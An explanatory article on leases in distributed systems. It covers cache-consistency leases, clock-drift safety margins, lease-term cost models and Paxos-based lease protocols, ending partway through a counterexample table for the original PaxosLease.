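# Leases in distributed systems and what they guarantee under partial failure

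## What is a lease, and why does partial failure call for one?

In distributed computing, where several machines cooperate by sending messages over a network, a lease is a right that expires after a limited time unless its holder renews it. The right might be permission to write to a file, to answer queries from a cached copy of a record, or to act as leader of a group of database servers. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) introduced the idea as a way to keep cached files consistent, and lock services and replicated databases have since adopted it. In all these systems, a machine holding a right may stop responding, and the other machines need to recover the right without first learning what went wrong.

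The grantor is the server, or group of servers, that issues a lease and refuses conflicting requests while the lease is in effect. The holder is the machine or program that receives the lease. The term is how long the lease lasts, often only seconds, and renewal extends it. For example, a holder with a ten-second lease might ask for ten more seconds after seven have passed.

### A machine goes silent

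*Safe Caching in a Distributed File System for Network Attached Storage* (Burns, Rees and Long, 2000) describes a case that shows why a lease is useful. The file system, IBM's Storage Tank, had two networks. Client computers read and wrote shared disks directly over a storage network, and used a separate control network to reach a server that gave out locks, each an exclusive right to use a file. In the smallest possible installation, with one server, one disk and two clients, A and B, suppose A holds the lock on a file and is writing to it. The server sends A a message and gets no reply. Then B asks to write to the same file.

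The missing reply is the only information the server has, and it could have several causes. A may have suffered a crash fault, in which a component simply stops, as when a power supply burns out. In that case A will write nothing more. A may instead be overloaded, and its reply will arrive in a minute. Or there may be a partition, a network fault that leaves working machines unable to reach one another. A partition is the dangerous case in Storage Tank because the control network can fail while the storage network keeps working. A then continues writing to the disk although the server cannot reach it.

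In a partial failure, some machines or links fail while the rest keep working. Waldo, Wyant and colleagues (1994), in *A Note on Distributed Computing*, argue that this makes distributed programs fundamentally different from ordinary ones. On a single computer, either everything fails together or the operating system can detect which program died. A network has no component that can always detect what failed, and a broken link looks exactly like a dead processor at the far end of it. Sending a message again does not help much, since a second unanswered message has the same possible explanations as the first. Resending can also do harm. Waldo and colleagues imagine a program that resends a work request whenever it times out, so that some jobs run two, three or four times because the requests that seemed lost had arrived.

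### Wait for ever, take the lock back, or let it run out

The server could honour A's lock until A releases it, but if A has crashed for good, nobody can write to that file again without outside intervention. Lampson wrote in *How to Build a Highly Available System Using Consensus* (1996) that plain locks add little overhead but do not tolerate faults, because a process that fails while holding one blocks every other process that needs it.

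Alternatively, the server could stop waiting and give the lock to B. This is the right decision if A has crashed, but if A is only cut off, two clients are now writing to one file without coordination. How bad that is depends on how clients reach the data. Burns and colleagues point out that many file systems safely take locks back from silent clients because every read and write passes through the server. A client that cannot reach the server cannot reach the files either, and if it comes back with an old lock, the server refuses the request. Storage Tank lacked this protection because its disks accepted commands from any client.

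GitHub's *October 21 post-incident analysis* (2018) shows how much disruption can follow from replacing a machine that is unreachable but still working. Routine maintenance cut the link between the company's East Coast network hub and its main East Coast data center for 43 seconds. Failover software elsewhere formed a quorum, a set of servers, usually a majority, large enough that any two such sets share a member (any two groups of three out of five must overlap). The quorum moved database writes to the West Coast. When the link came back, each coast held writes that the other lacked, including 954 on the East Coast side of one busy cluster. GitHub's service was degraded for 24 hours and 11 minutes while engineers repaired the databases.

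The quorum prevented rival groups from choosing rival replacements, as intended, but it had no effect on writes that the old databases had already accepted. A lease would have helped only partly. It would have made the West Coast wait until the East Coast's right to accept writes expired, and if that right had more than 43 seconds left, there would have been no failover. But a lease does not copy data, so in a longer outage, any writes still waiting for replication when it began would still have been missing from the West Coast.

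The remaining option for the Storage Tank server is a lease. A's right to the file lasts for a limited term, and A stops using the file when its own clock shows the term has ended. The server waits out the same term, plus a margin for disagreement between the clocks, and then gives the lock to B without ever finding out what happened to A. In Storage Tank, a client that fails to renew its lease also uses the last part of the term to finish operations under way and write its unsaved changes to disk, so that B finds the file in a usable state.

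| What the server does | If A has crashed | If A is cut off but still running |
|---|---|---|
| Honours the lock indefinitely | B waits for ever | B waits until A reappears |
| Breaks the lock on suspicion | B proceeds at once | A and B may both write |
| Lets a lease run out | B waits for the rest of the term | B waits for the rest of the term, and A has stopped by then |

Under the lease, B waits equally long in both cases, so the server doesn't need to know which one occurred. The drawback is that B must wait even when someone next to A could see that it had crashed. Lampson describes the resulting trade-off, in which a shorter term reduces the wait after a failure but requires more work for renewals.

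Computer scientists describe such choices in terms of safety and liveness. Safety means that nothing bad happens, such as two clients writing to the file at once. Liveness means that something useful eventually happens, such as B getting to write. A permanent lock preserves safety but can leave B waiting forever. If the lock is broken whenever its holder is suspected of having failed, B can proceed, but both clients may end up writing at once. A lease is meant to preserve both safety and liveness, though B may have to wait for it to expire.

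A lock with an expiry time is a lease only if the server and the client holding the lock both count the same interval, and the client acts when it ends. Gray and Cheriton discuss an earlier Xerox file system whose locks had timeouts but did not meet this condition. The timeout set the minimum time before the server could break a lock. Clients ignored it, and the server could not reliably tell them when it broke a lock. A client could therefore never rely on still having its lock, and Gray and Cheriton conclude that the scheme amounted to a lease with a term of zero.

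That requirement also limits the faults a lease can tolerate. A crashed holder does no harm because it stops. In a Byzantine fault, a component departs from its protocol in any way, including deliberately. For example, a client might keep writing after its lease has expired. Gray and Cheriton claim consistency only in the absence of certain Byzantine faults, and they include a badly wrong clock among them.

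### What messages alone cannot settle

In the asynchronous model, no exchange of messages can establish whether a silent A has crashed or is only slow. This standard theoretical model assumes no known bound on how long a message takes to arrive or how long a machine takes to perform a single step. Even if every delay is finite, a reply could always take longer than the time already waited, so silence never proves a crash, however long it lasts.

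In 1985 Fischer, Lynch and Paterson showed in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* that this can prevent consensus, the problem of getting several processes to agree on one value. Database servers face this problem when they must all either commit or discard a transaction. The paper simplifies the problem as far as possible. The processes choose between 0 and 1, and only some process has to decide eventually. The network delivers every message correctly and exactly once, though possibly late and out of order. At most one process crashes, and none is Byzantine. But the processes have no synchronized clocks, hence no timeouts, and no way to detect a crash. Even then, every deterministic protocol that can decide either value, but never both in the same run, has at least one possible run in which no process ever decides.

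The proof follows states of the system from which 0 and 1 are both still possible outcomes; call these undecided.

1. Some starting state is undecided. Suppose every starting state led to a fixed outcome. Change the processes' inputs one at a time, moving from a start that leads to 0 towards a start that leads to 1. Somewhere along the way the outcome flips because of a single process's input. Now let that process take no steps at all. The others have identical information in both cases, so they decide the same way in both, which contradicts the flip.
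2. An undecided system can stay undecided. Pick any message awaiting delivery. There is always some order of events that delivers it and leaves both outcomes open. If there were not, the outcome would at some point hinge on whether one particular process took one extra step before receiving the message. Suppose that process pauses just there. The others have to decide without it, since it might be dead. Yet when it wakes it can still take either path, and one of the two contradicts what the others have decided.

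If the second step repeats forever, every message is delivered and no process crashes, but the processes never reach a decision. The possibility of a crash is enough to prevent a decision, because it means the protocol must be able to finish without any given member.

Chandra and Toueg, in *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems* (1996), trace the impossibility to the same difficulty the Storage Tank server faces in telling a crashed process from one that is "very slow". The theorem does not rule out agreement in real systems. Fischer and colleagues took it as a reason to adopt models with more realistic timing assumptions, or to require less of a solution, such as a decision with probability 1 instead of certainty.

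### What a clock adds

*The Timed Asynchronous Distributed System Model* (Cristian and Fetzer, 1999) describes a more realistic model. Messages may still arrive late or never, and processes may still stall or crash, with no limit on how often. However, each process can read a local clock whose rate of drift from real time has a known bound. Cristian and Fetzer argue that this extra assumption is easy to meet in practice because all workstations on the market already contained such clocks.

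It allows what they call communication by time. Suppose process P sends process Q a message making Q the leader for ten seconds. Q uses the message only if it arrived quickly enough, and stops acting as leader when its ten seconds are up. P waits ten seconds plus an allowance for delivery time and clock drift (the difference in the rate at which two clocks advance), then becomes leader itself. By then P knows that Q's leadership is over without having received anything from Q. This holds even if Q crashed, stalled, or never received the message. For this reason, Gray and Cheriton had already seen leases as more than a caching technique. They regarded drawing conclusions from the passage of time, possibly with no communication, as a fundamental part of distributed systems.

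Leases are consistent with the 1985 theorem because they add an assumption about clocks that the asynchronous model lacks, and they depend on that assumption. In his paper on Google's lock service, *The Chubby lock service for loosely-coupled distributed systems* (2006), Burrows notes that the consensus protocol Paxos needs clocks only for liveness. If its timing assumptions fail, Paxos may stall, but its members will not decide on different values. A lease needs clocks for safety, because if A's clock runs too slowly, A will keep using a right that the server has already given to B.

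Leases and consensus work well together. A single server can grant leases on its own, but it can also crash, so important systems use a group of servers that agree on each grant by consensus. Chubby usually has five, of which three must be running. Because consensus requires many messages, Lampson advises using it sparingly. The servers agree once on who holds the lease, and the holder then works alone until the term ends.

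### Two mechanisms that look like leases

Caches often attach an expiry time, or time-to-live, to their data. In the Domain Name System, which translates names into network addresses, a server sets how long a client may keep an answer. The address can change during that time, so if a website moves and the time-to-live is an hour, some visitors may go to the old address for up to an hour.

A lease on cached data rules this out, because the grantor delays any change until each holder has approved it or that holder's lease has expired. The data can therefore be linearizable, meaning that the system behaves as if there were one copy and each operation took effect at a single instant. For example, once a write has changed a balance from 50 to 80, every later read returns 80. The two arrangements can look identical from the client's side. Gray and Cheriton mention a directory service, designed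 by Lampson, whose clients discarded entries at a time the server had set, much as in the Domain Name System. But its servers could not modify an entry before that time, so they treat the rule as equivalent to one of their own lease policies.

A heartbeat is a short message that a machine sends at regular intervals, say once a second, to show that it is running. In a scheme that Chandra and Toueg outline, a process that goes too long without receiving another's heartbeat adds the sender to a list of suspects. If a heartbeat then arrives, the process takes the sender off the list and allows more time in future. The timeout is a guess, and the scheme is designed on the assumption that some guesses will be wrong. As Cristian and Fetzer put it, a missing heartbeat shows only that either the sender or the message has suffered a failure.

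When a lease expires, the holder's right ends whether or not the holder is still alive, and a later heartbeat does not restore it. Lease expiry is easy to confuse with failure detection because one message often both shows that a client is alive and renews its lease. In Storage Tank, for example, any client message that the server acknowledges also renews the client's lease. A program that reassigns a right as soon as heartbeats stop, without waiting out a term that the holder is also counting, is breaking a lock merely because it suspects the holder has failed. Chandra and Toueg describe how Isis, an earlier toolkit for distributed programs, forced a working process to crash if it wrongly suspected that the process had already crashed.

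## How did the first leases keep file caches consistent, and how long should they last?

A workstation that keeps copies of files in memory does not have to fetch them from the file server again, but a copy goes out of date when somebody else changes the file. Before leases, a file system could make workstations check each copy before using it or have the server announce every change. The Andrew file system at Carnegie Mellon University tried both methods.

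In the Andrew prototype, a workstation asked the server whether its copy was current each time a program opened a file. Howard, Kazar and colleagues, in *Scale and Performance in a Distributed File System*, measured calls to five servers over a month and found that, on average, about 62% were these checks and only about 6% transferred a file. The revised version dropped the checks and relied on the server to notify workstations of changes, which works only if the notices arrive. Gray and Cheriton note that when the server could not reach a workstation, it let the change go ahead. The workstation could then keep using the old copy until it next contacted the server, which it tried to do every ten minutes.

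Sun Microsystems' Network File System (NFS) guaranteed even less. Its clients compared a file's modification time with that of their copy, but they also cached the modification time. Macklem points out in *Not Quite NFS, Soft Cache Consistency for NFS* (1994) that this cached time was often several seconds old, so clients often read stale data after a change.

Gray and Cheriton described both versions of Andrew as leases with extreme terms. Checking at every use amounts to a term of zero, which never delays a writer but requires an exchange of messages for each read. Promising to announce every change amounts to an infinite term, which requires few messages while the network works but causes the same problem as a permanent lock when a client disappears. They proposed a term of a few seconds instead.

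### Reading and writing under a lease

Gray and Cheriton worked on V, a distributed operating system at Stanford whose workstations fetched files from a server. The caches were write-through, meaning that a workstation sent each change to the server at once. The server therefore always had the latest version, and no program could read a change that a workstation crash might later erase. The protocol has four parts:

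1. **Fetch.** When a workstation first reads a file, the server sends the contents together with a lease. During the term, the server will not let anyone change the file without this workstation's approval.
2. **Cached reads.** Until the lease expires, the workstation reads its own copy without contacting the server.
3. **Renewal.** After expiry the copy stays in memory, but the workstation must extend the lease before using it again. If the file has changed in the meantime, the workstation also gets the new version.
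4. **Writes.** When someone asks to change the file, the server requests approval from every workstation with an unexpired lease. Each one discards its copy before approving. The server makes the change once every holder has either approved it or reached the end of its term.

Many workstations can hold leases on the same file at once, since each lease gives only a right to be consulted before a change.

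In Gray and Cheriton's example, someone is preparing a document on a workstation with the typesetting program latex. The first run fetches the program with a ten-second lease. A second run five seconds later uses the copy in memory without contacting the server. Once the ten seconds are up, the next run has to check with the server first. If an administrator installs a new version of latex four seconds into the lease, the workstation normally approves within milliseconds and the installation goes ahead. If someone has unplugged the workstation, the installation waits the remaining six seconds until the lease expires.

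The lease has to cover the program's contents, the record that the name "latex" refers to this file, and the user's permission to run it, because the workstation needs all three in its cache to open latex a second time without asking the server. Renaming the file or changing its permissions therefore counts as a write. The server grants no new leases on a file while a write to it is pending, because a steady stream of new readers could otherwise keep the writer waiting forever.

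### Why failures cause delays but not stale reads

Gray (1990) reduced the protocol to two rules in his doctoral thesis, *Performance and Fault-Tolerance in a Cache for Distributed File Service*. The server must not write to a file while any client holds an unexpired lease on it and has not approved the write. A client may use its copy only while it holds a lease and has not approved a write since obtaining the copy.

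The server can wait for a lease to expire, and the client can stop using its copy when the lease expires, without either receiving a message. A lost message or a broken cable may therefore delay a read or a write, but it cannot make a client treat old data as current. This is why Gray and Cheriton claim that non-Byzantine failures affect performance and not correctness.

A client that crashes or is cut off can delay a write only until its lease expires. If it is only cut off, it can safely keep reading its cached copy until then, because nobody can change the file in the meantime. Without a cache, it would have lost access to the file as soon as the link failed.

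A server crash is harder to handle because the restarted server may have lost its record of who holds leases, while clients are still reading under them. Gray and Cheriton have the server save only the longest term it has granted and delay all writes for that long after restarting. If the longest term is ten seconds, nobody can write for ten seconds. Gray expected many servers to take longer than that to restart, in which case they would need no further delay. A server could instead record every lease on disk, but Gray and Cheriton thought this was worth the extra disk traffic only if terms were much longer than the server's recovery time.

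The claim depends on a server disk that preserves completed writes, as well as on reasonably accurate clocks. It also covers only consistency. If a user cannot save a file for ten seconds, Gray and Cheriton would class the delay as a loss of performance, but that distinction may not matter to the user.

### The cost of a lease

Besides lengthening the wait after a failure, a longer term causes more false sharing, in which a client's lease delays a write even though the client has stopped using the file. Suppose a workstation reads a file once at noon under a one-hour lease, and a user at another workstation saves a change at 12:05. The server has to consult the first workstation, and perhaps wait for it, before making the change. A ten-second lease would already have expired, so the server could have made the change immediately.

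Gray and Cheriton compared lease terms by estimating how many messages the server must handle to keep caches consistent. Their model has one server and assumes that reads and writes occur at random, at steady average rates.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| N | number of clients |
| R | reads per second by each client |
| W | writes per second by each client |
| S | number of caches that share the file when someone writes to it |
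| m_prop | time a message takes to cross the network |
| m_proc | time a machine takes to send or receive a message |
| ε | allowance for disagreement between clocks |
| t_s | term of the lease at the server |
| t_c | effective term, during which the client can use the lease |

The effective term is shorter than the term at the server because the grant takes time to arrive and the client must allow for clock error:

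t_c = max(0, t_s − (m_prop + 2·m_proc) − ε)

Gray's thesis puts m_prop at 1 millisecond, m_proc at 0.25 milliseconds and ε at 100 milliseconds. With these values, a ten-second lease gives the client about 9.9 seconds of use. A 100-millisecond lease gives it none but could still delay a writer, so a term of zero is better than a very short one.

The first read after a lease expires costs two messages, a request for renewal and a reply. During the new term the client makes R·t_c further reads on average, all without contacting the server. One exchange thus serves 1 + R·t_c reads, and with N clients the server handles this many renewal messages per second:

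2NR / (1 + R·t_c)

Writes to shared files also require approval messages. The server sends one multicast message, addressed to many machines, and gets S − 1 replies, because the writer's own request counts as its approval. That makes S messages per write, or NSW per second. If only the writer has the file in its cache, S is 1 and the server needs no approval messages.

With a zero term, each read costs two messages and writes need no approval, for a total of 2NR per second. A lease on a shared file reduces the load if renewals and approvals together come to less than that. Gray and Cheriton define a benefit factor

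α = 2R / (SW)

which is the cost of checking every read divided by the cost of approving every write. A lease pays when α is above 1 and

t_c > 1 / (R(α − 1))

If α is below 1, the approvals alone cost more than checking every read, and no term is long enough to help.

Few files come near that limit at the rates in Gray's thesis, where R is 1.44 and W is 0.0399. For a file in ten caches, α is about 7.2, and a lease is worthwhile once its effective term exceeds about 0.11 seconds. α falls below 1 only if a file is in more than 72 caches whenever it is written.

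In the 1989 measurements, R was 0.864 reads per second. Under a ten-second lease on an unshared file, one exchange serves about 1 + 8.64 = 9.64 reads, so the server handles about a tenth of the consistency traffic it would with a zero term. Most of the saving comes from the first few seconds of the term. By the same formula, a one-second lease leaves about 54% of the traffic and a thirty-second lease about 4%.

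In the formula, renewal traffic keeps falling as t_c grows, so whenever α is above 1, an infinite term produces the fewest messages. The reasons to stop at ten seconds are failures and false sharing, which the message count leaves out. Gray and Cheriton argue for a short term because extending it past ten seconds would save very little more traffic.

### How good is the evidence for ten seconds?

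In the 1989 measurements, consistency checks made up 30% of the server's traffic when leases had a zero term. A ten-second term removed about nine-tenths of these checks, cutting the server's total traffic by 27%, to 4.5% above the level with an infinite term. For files shared by ten caches, Gray and Cheriton calculated that a ten-second term would cut total traffic by 20%, to 4.1% above the level with an infinite term.

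The figures for shared files come entirely from the model, because the measurements did not include clients competing for a file. They were a trace, or log, of the file requests made while one workstation recompiled the V file server. The model also ignores queues at a busy server. Gray and Cheriton acknowledged these limits and said that systems with more write-sharing, such as distributed transaction processing, needed further study.

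For unshared files the evidence is better. When they replayed the trace in a simulation, the results were close to the formula's but somewhat more favourable to short leases, because real programs read files in bursts and one renewal can cover a whole burst. Gray found the same in a later trace, also from one client. At the later trace's higher read rate, the formula predicts that a ten-second lease leaves 6% to 7% of the consistency traffic, and the simulation left about 5%.

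Gray also considered a slower network, with a round trip of 100 milliseconds. Checking every read would make programs respond almost 15% more slowly, against about 1% with a ten-second lease. (The 1989 paper gives a penalty of 10.1% for ten seconds at the same delay, which is hard to reconcile with its own read rate.)

Macklem built leases into a variant of NFS and found that five to ten seconds was too short. Unlike V's clients, his could hold a write lease, which let them collect changes in memory and send them to the server later. A short term forced them to send the changes too soon. About thirty seconds worked best in his experiments on a local network, so he made that the default and set a maximum of one minute.

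On a benchmark of copying, searching and compiling files, Macklem's system made 1,718 calls to the server, compared with 2,894 for ordinary NFS, and finished about 16% sooner. A significant part of the gain came from delaying writes. But with delayed writes, a server too busy to answer a renewal request might let the lease expire before the client's changes arrived. Macklem's server therefore waited for a quiet period after expiry before treating such a lease as over. Nobody had used the system in production when he wrote, and he remarked that people on his campus needed file locking far more than fully consistent caches.

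### One renewal for many files

Gray and Cheriton intended lease terms to vary by file and client. A file that many clients keep changing might get a term of zero, and a distant client might get a longer term to make up for the time its messages take to travel.

The first lease design treated installed files specially. These are files such as commands and program libraries, which everyone reads and administrators seldom change. They accounted for almost half the reads in the V trace and none of the writes. If a thousand workstations held separate leases on latex, installing a new version would send the server a thousand approvals at once, and one unplugged machine would still make the administrator wait. Instead, the server can cover a whole directory with one lease and regularly multicast an extension to all clients. To change a file, the server leaves it out of the next extension and waits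 for the current term to end, so it does not need to know which clients hold the lease.

Clients can also send fewer messages by renewing all their leases at once. Gray split the files in his later trace into two groups and simulated renewing each group separately. The client needed about 50% more renewals than when it renewed all its leases together.

This way of sharing the overhead became important on the web, where several minutes or more may pass before someone returns to a page. A ten-second lease has usually expired by then, so the browser must check with the server each time, just as it would with a zero term. A lease long enough to avoid the checks could hold up changes to the page for hours if a reader's computer lost its connection.

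Yin, Alvisi and colleagues, in *Using Leases to Support Server-Driven Consistency in Large-Scale Systems*, solved this with two leases. The client gets a long lease on each object, such as a web page, and a short lease on the volume, which is a group of objects on the same server. It may use a cached object only while both leases are valid, and the server may change the object as soon as either has expired. Suppose the object leases last a day and the volume lease lasts ten seconds. Someone who revisits a dozen pages of a site within a few seconds needs to renew only the volume lease. If that person's computer then becomes unreachable, the server waits at most ten seconds before changing any of the pages.

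When the computer comes back, it may still have a day-long lease on a page that changed while it was away, and renewing only the volume lease would make the old copy usable again. The server therefore keeps a list of clients that may have missed a notice. To renew the volume lease, a client on the list must first send the version numbers of its cached objects. The server then extends the leases on unchanged objects and cancels the others.

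Yin and colleagues also tested a refinement called delayed invalidation. A client whose volume lease has expired cannot use any object in that volume without contacting the server, so the server can wait to tell it about changes. The server saves the notices and sends them together if the client contacts it again.

A simulation compared volume leases with ordinary leases, using about a million page and file reads from web browsers on 33 workstations at Boston University in 1995. When no write could wait more than ten seconds for an unreachable client, volume leases reduced the number of messages by 32%, or by 39% with delayed invalidation. With a limit of 100 seconds, the reductions were 30% and 40%.

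The traces recorded real reads but not when pages changed, so Yin and colleagues generated the writes from earlier studies of web servers. They also gave clients unlimited cache space, which they acknowledged would exaggerate the differences between schemes. In one simulated scheme, browsers used each cached copy for 100,000 seconds, a little over a day, without checking it with the server, much as they would with a time-to-live. This scheme took about 15% fewer messages than delayed invalidation with the 100-second limit, but about 1% of reads returned out-of-date pages.

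## How can only one party hold a lease when clocks drift and servers restart?

The holder of an exclusive lease and the server that granted it measure the lease's duration on separate clocks, so they may disagree about when it ends. *Bodega* (Hu, Arpaci-Dusseau and Arpaci-Dusseau, 2025) states the invariant that makes this disagreement harmless: the lease must never expire at the grantor before it expires at the holder. The grantor then refuses everyone else for the whole period in which the holder may act.

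To satisfy the rule, the holder must start counting no later than the grantor does. Suppose a grantor starts a ten-second timer and its reply takes three seconds to arrive. If the holder starts its own ten seconds on arrival, it will still be using the lease three seconds after the grantor is free to give it to someone else. Gray and Cheriton subtracted the message delay from the holder's term. The holder can also count from when it sent its request, which is always before the grantor received it, so nobody has to estimate the delay.

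In Bodega, the holder times its lease from the arrival of each renewal, so the grantor needs a limit on how late the first renewal can arrive. The grantor therefore sends a preliminary message, and the holder accepts the first renewal only if it follows within a fixed period. The grantor can then calculate a safe expiry time even if it never receives the holder's acknowledgement.

### Which clock errors are dangerous

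The holder must also not count for longer than the grantor. Gray and Cheriton pointed out that only some clock errors can cause this:

| | Clock runs slow | Clock runs fast |
|---|---|---|
| Holder | Unsafe: the holder keeps using a lease that the grantor regards as over | Safe: the holder stops early and has to renew more often |
| Grantor | Safe: other machines wait longer than necessary | Unsafe: the grantor may give the lease to someone else too soon |

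The grantor can allow for the unsafe clock errors by counting for longer than the holder. *PaxosLease Revisited* (Trencséni, 2026) gives the necessary margin. Let the holder count for a duration D_P and the grantor for D_A. Suppose every clock runs at between 1 − ρ and 1 + ρ times the rate of real time, so that ρ = 0.01 means an error of at most 1%. In the worst case, the holder has the slowest permitted clock and the grantor has the fastest.

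1. The slow holder takes D_P / (1 − ρ) seconds of real time to count D_P seconds.
2. The fast grantor takes D_A / (1 + ρ) seconds of real time to count D_A seconds.
3. The holder must finish first, so D_P / (1 − ρ) ≤ D_A / (1 + ρ), which gives

D_A ≥ D_P(1 + ρ) / (1 − ρ)

For a ten-second lease with ρ = 0.1%, the grantor must count at least 10 × 1.001 / 0.999, or about 10.02 seconds. With ρ = 1%, it must count about 10.20 seconds. If both sides counted exactly ten seconds at ρ = 1%, the holder might keep using the lease until 10.10 seconds of real time, while the grantor could grant it again at 9.90. Two machines could then hold the lease for a fifth of a second. The margin grows with the term, so an hour-long lease at 1% needs about 73 extra seconds. Hu and colleagues divide the margin between the two sides, so the holder stops slightly before the term ends and the grantor waits until slightly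 after.

### Why the time of day does not matter

The derivation never compares one clock's reading with another's. The holder's clock can show noon while the grantor's shows three o'clock, provided both count ten seconds accurately enough. Gray and Cheriton likewise require only a known bound on drift, provided the grantor sends the term as a duration. If it sends an expiry time instead, such as 12:00:10, the clocks must also agree on the time. A holder whose clock was two minutes behind would use such a lease for two minutes too long.

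A program that measures a duration by reading the time-of-day clock runs a similar risk, because an administrator or a synchronization service can reset that clock. Suppose a lease is due to end at 12:00:10 and, at 12:00:08, the synchronization service sets the holder's clock back by five seconds. The holder will now treat the lease as valid for seven more seconds instead of two. No value of ρ covers this, since the jump can be any size. Operating systems provide a monotonic clock, which counts elapsed time from an arbitrary starting point and never goes backwards. Resetting the time of day does not affect it, so it is the right clock for timing a lease.

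### Granting a lease without writing to disk

When servers grant leases through the consensus protocol Paxos, every server must write to disk before each of its two replies, so that it can still honour its commitments after a restart.

*FaTLease* (Hupfeld, Kolbeck and colleagues, 2008) found this too slow for XtreemFS, a distributed file system that needed a separate lease for every open file. In its tests, the disk writes added about 33 milliseconds to each negotiation. When another program was writing heavily to the same disk, ordinary Paxos failed to negotiate any leases.

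FaTLease can keep its records in memory because leases expire. A restarted server has lost its records, but this doesn't matter if it stays out of negotiations until every lease it might have recorded has ended. Gray and Cheriton's file server delayed writes after a restart for the same reason. A restarted FaTLease server waits for the longest permitted lease term plus the largest permitted difference between clocks. It has to allow for the clock difference because FaTLease uses absolute expiry times, which also means that servers must keep their clocks roughly synchronized.

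FaTLease runs a new instance of Paxos for each successive lease. In *Flease* (2011), Kolbeck, Högqvist and colleagues, some of whom also worked on FaTLease, replace this with a single record for each resource. Every server keeps the record in memory, and a proposer reads and updates it through a majority. Their earlier report, *Fault-Tolerant and Decentralized Lease Coordination in Distributed Systems* (2010), contains a proof that at most one lease is valid at any time. Flease still needs clocks that agree to within a fixed limit, for example one second.

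PaxosLease removed that requirement by sending only durations. Trencseni, Gazso and Reinhardt used it to choose the master server in two open-source databases, Keyspace and ScalienDB, before describing it in *PaxosLease* (2012). In September 2026 Trencséni published a corrected version after finding that the original could give the lease to two machines at once.

### The corrected PaxosLease

The machines that want the lease are proposers, and the servers that jointly grant it are acceptors. One computer often plays both roles.

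A simple vote would already be safe. Each acceptor would support the first proposer to ask and start a timer, and a proposer with a majority would hold the lease. But with three proposers and three acceptors, each proposer might get one vote, and all of them would have to wait for the timers to run out and try again, probably with the same result. Trencseni and colleagues therefore borrowed the two rounds of Paxos. In the corrected version they work as follows:

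1. A proposer chooses a ballot, a number that no proposer has used before, and sends it to every acceptor in a Prepare message. It sets itself a deadline D_P from that moment. Each acceptor promises to reject lower ballots from then on and reports any unexpired lease in its records.
2. If a majority report no such lease, the proposer sends an Accept message. An acceptor records the proposer as owner and starts a timer of length D_A, unless it has promised a higher ballot or still has an unexpired lease on record for a different owner.
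3. Once a majority have accepted, the proposer holds the lease until the deadline it set in step 1. If that deadline has already passed, it has to start again.
4. To renew, the holder goes through both rounds again with a higher ballot before its deadline. An acceptor that reports exactly the lease under renewal counts as free.
5. To give up the lease early, the holder stops acting as owner and then sends a Release message with the lease's ballot. An acceptor deletes its record only if the owner and the ballot both match.
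6. An acceptor that restarts after a crash ignores all messages about leases for a quarantine period, D_Q.

With a ten-second lease and ρ = 0.1%, a proposer that sends its Prepare message at time zero treats its lease as expired at ten seconds by its own clock. An acceptor that accepts 0.2 seconds later refuses other owners until about 10.22 seconds. Only the holder can determine with certainty who has the lease. It can notify other machines, but they cannot measure how long its message took to arrive, so they cannot calculate exactly how much of the lease is left.

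The ballot in a release has to match because messages can arrive late. Suppose a holder releases its lease and soon acquires a new one. If acceptors checked only the owner's name, a delayed copy of the first release could delete the second lease while the holder was still using it.

The quarantine must satisfy the same inequality as the acceptor's timer, D_Q ≥ D_P(1 + ρ) / (1 − ρ). If the acceptor lost a lease from its records, the proposer had set the deadline for that attempt before the crash, so the deadline will have passed when the quarantine ends. The 2012 protocol made restarted acceptors wait for the longest lease term allowed anywhere in the system. Even with the shorter wait, if a majority of acceptors restart at once, nobody can obtain or renew the lease until the quarantine ends, and the current holder loses it in the meantime.

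### A restarted machine is a new owner

Proposers write one number to disk, a count of how many times they have started. Every ballot includes this count, which keeps ballots unique. The count also lets acceptors treat a restarted proposer as a different owner, even though it is the same computer. Hupfeld and colleagues noted that in FaTLease, a process that fails always loses its leases. In PaxosLease, a restarted holder has to wait for its own previous lease to run out, like any other machine.

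Trencséni found a sequence of events in which omitting the rule gives the lease two owners. A proposer X acquires the lease through acceptors 1 and 2 and then releases it, while its Accept and Release messages to acceptor 3 are still in transit. X restarts and its count of attempts begins again, so its next ballot is lower than its last one. Acceptor 2 also restarts, waits out its quarantine, and then helps X acquire the lease again, this time with acceptor 3.

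The old Accept message then reaches acceptor 3. It has a higher ballot and comes from the same computer, so an acceptor that ignored the restart would replace X's current lease with the released one. The old Release message would then delete that released lease, and a rival could acquire the lease through acceptors 1 and 3 while X was still using it.

### Why two majorities cannot grant the lease at once

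Trencséni argues by contradiction that the corrected rules allow only one holder. Suppose proposers X and Y both hold the lease at the same moment. Each has acceptances from a majority, and any two majorities have at least one acceptor in common. Say this acceptor accepted X's lease before Y's. X has not yet reached its deadline, and by the containment rule the acceptor's timer for X runs at least as long. The acceptor should therefore have refused Y. It could have accepted Y only if it had lost its record of X's lease early, and there are three ways in which an acceptor's record can change before it expires:

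- Another Accept message replaced it. Only a message from the same owner, with a ballot at least as high, can do this. The acceptor then has a lease for X that expires later than the first, so it still refuses Y.
- A Release message deleted it. X releases a lease only after it has stopped acting under it, so X would not be holding this lease now. A delayed release of one of X's earlier leases would not match the record. If X had released a later lease instead, it would already have moved on from this one, because the ballot under which a proposer acts never goes down between restarts.
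- A crash erased it. The acceptor could not then have accepted Y until the end of its quarantine. By that time X's deadline had passed, because X set it before the acceptor accepted the lease, and the quarantine lasts at least D_P.

Each case contradicts the assumption that X and Y hold the lease at the same time. The argument does not use the replies to Prepare messages. Under the corrected rules, the first round only keeps proposers from asking for leases they cannot get.

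### How the 2012 version could produce two owners

In December 2009 Trencséni described PaxosLease in an email to Leslie Lamport, the inventor of Paxos. Lamport had no time to study it, but suggested writing it in his specification language, TLA+, and debugging it with a model checker, which Trencséni did seventeen years later. A model checker explores every state that a small version of a system can reach, and reports any sequence of events that breaks a stated rule.

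The most serious fault was that an acceptor would overwrite another owner's unexpired lease if the new request had a high enough ballot. The 2012 paper relied on a proposer first hearing from a majority of acceptors that they were free. This was supposed to prevent any lease with majority support from being overwritten, but the proof did not account for acceptors losing their promises when they crash. The 2012 pseudocode also started the proposer's timer too late, when the replies to its Prepare message had arrived.

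The model checker found that these two faults together could produce two owners. The example below has two proposers and two acceptors, so a majority means both acceptors. The lease, the acceptors' timers and the quarantine all last two units of time.

| Time | Proposers X and Y | Both acceptors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | X sends a Prepare message with ballot 1, and Y sends one with ballot 2. Neither has started a timer. | They promise ballot 1 and then ballot 2, and report no lease. Then they crash, lose their promises, restart and enter quarantine. |
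| 1 | X and Y process the replies, start timers that end at time 3, and send Accept messages. | They are still in quarantine. |
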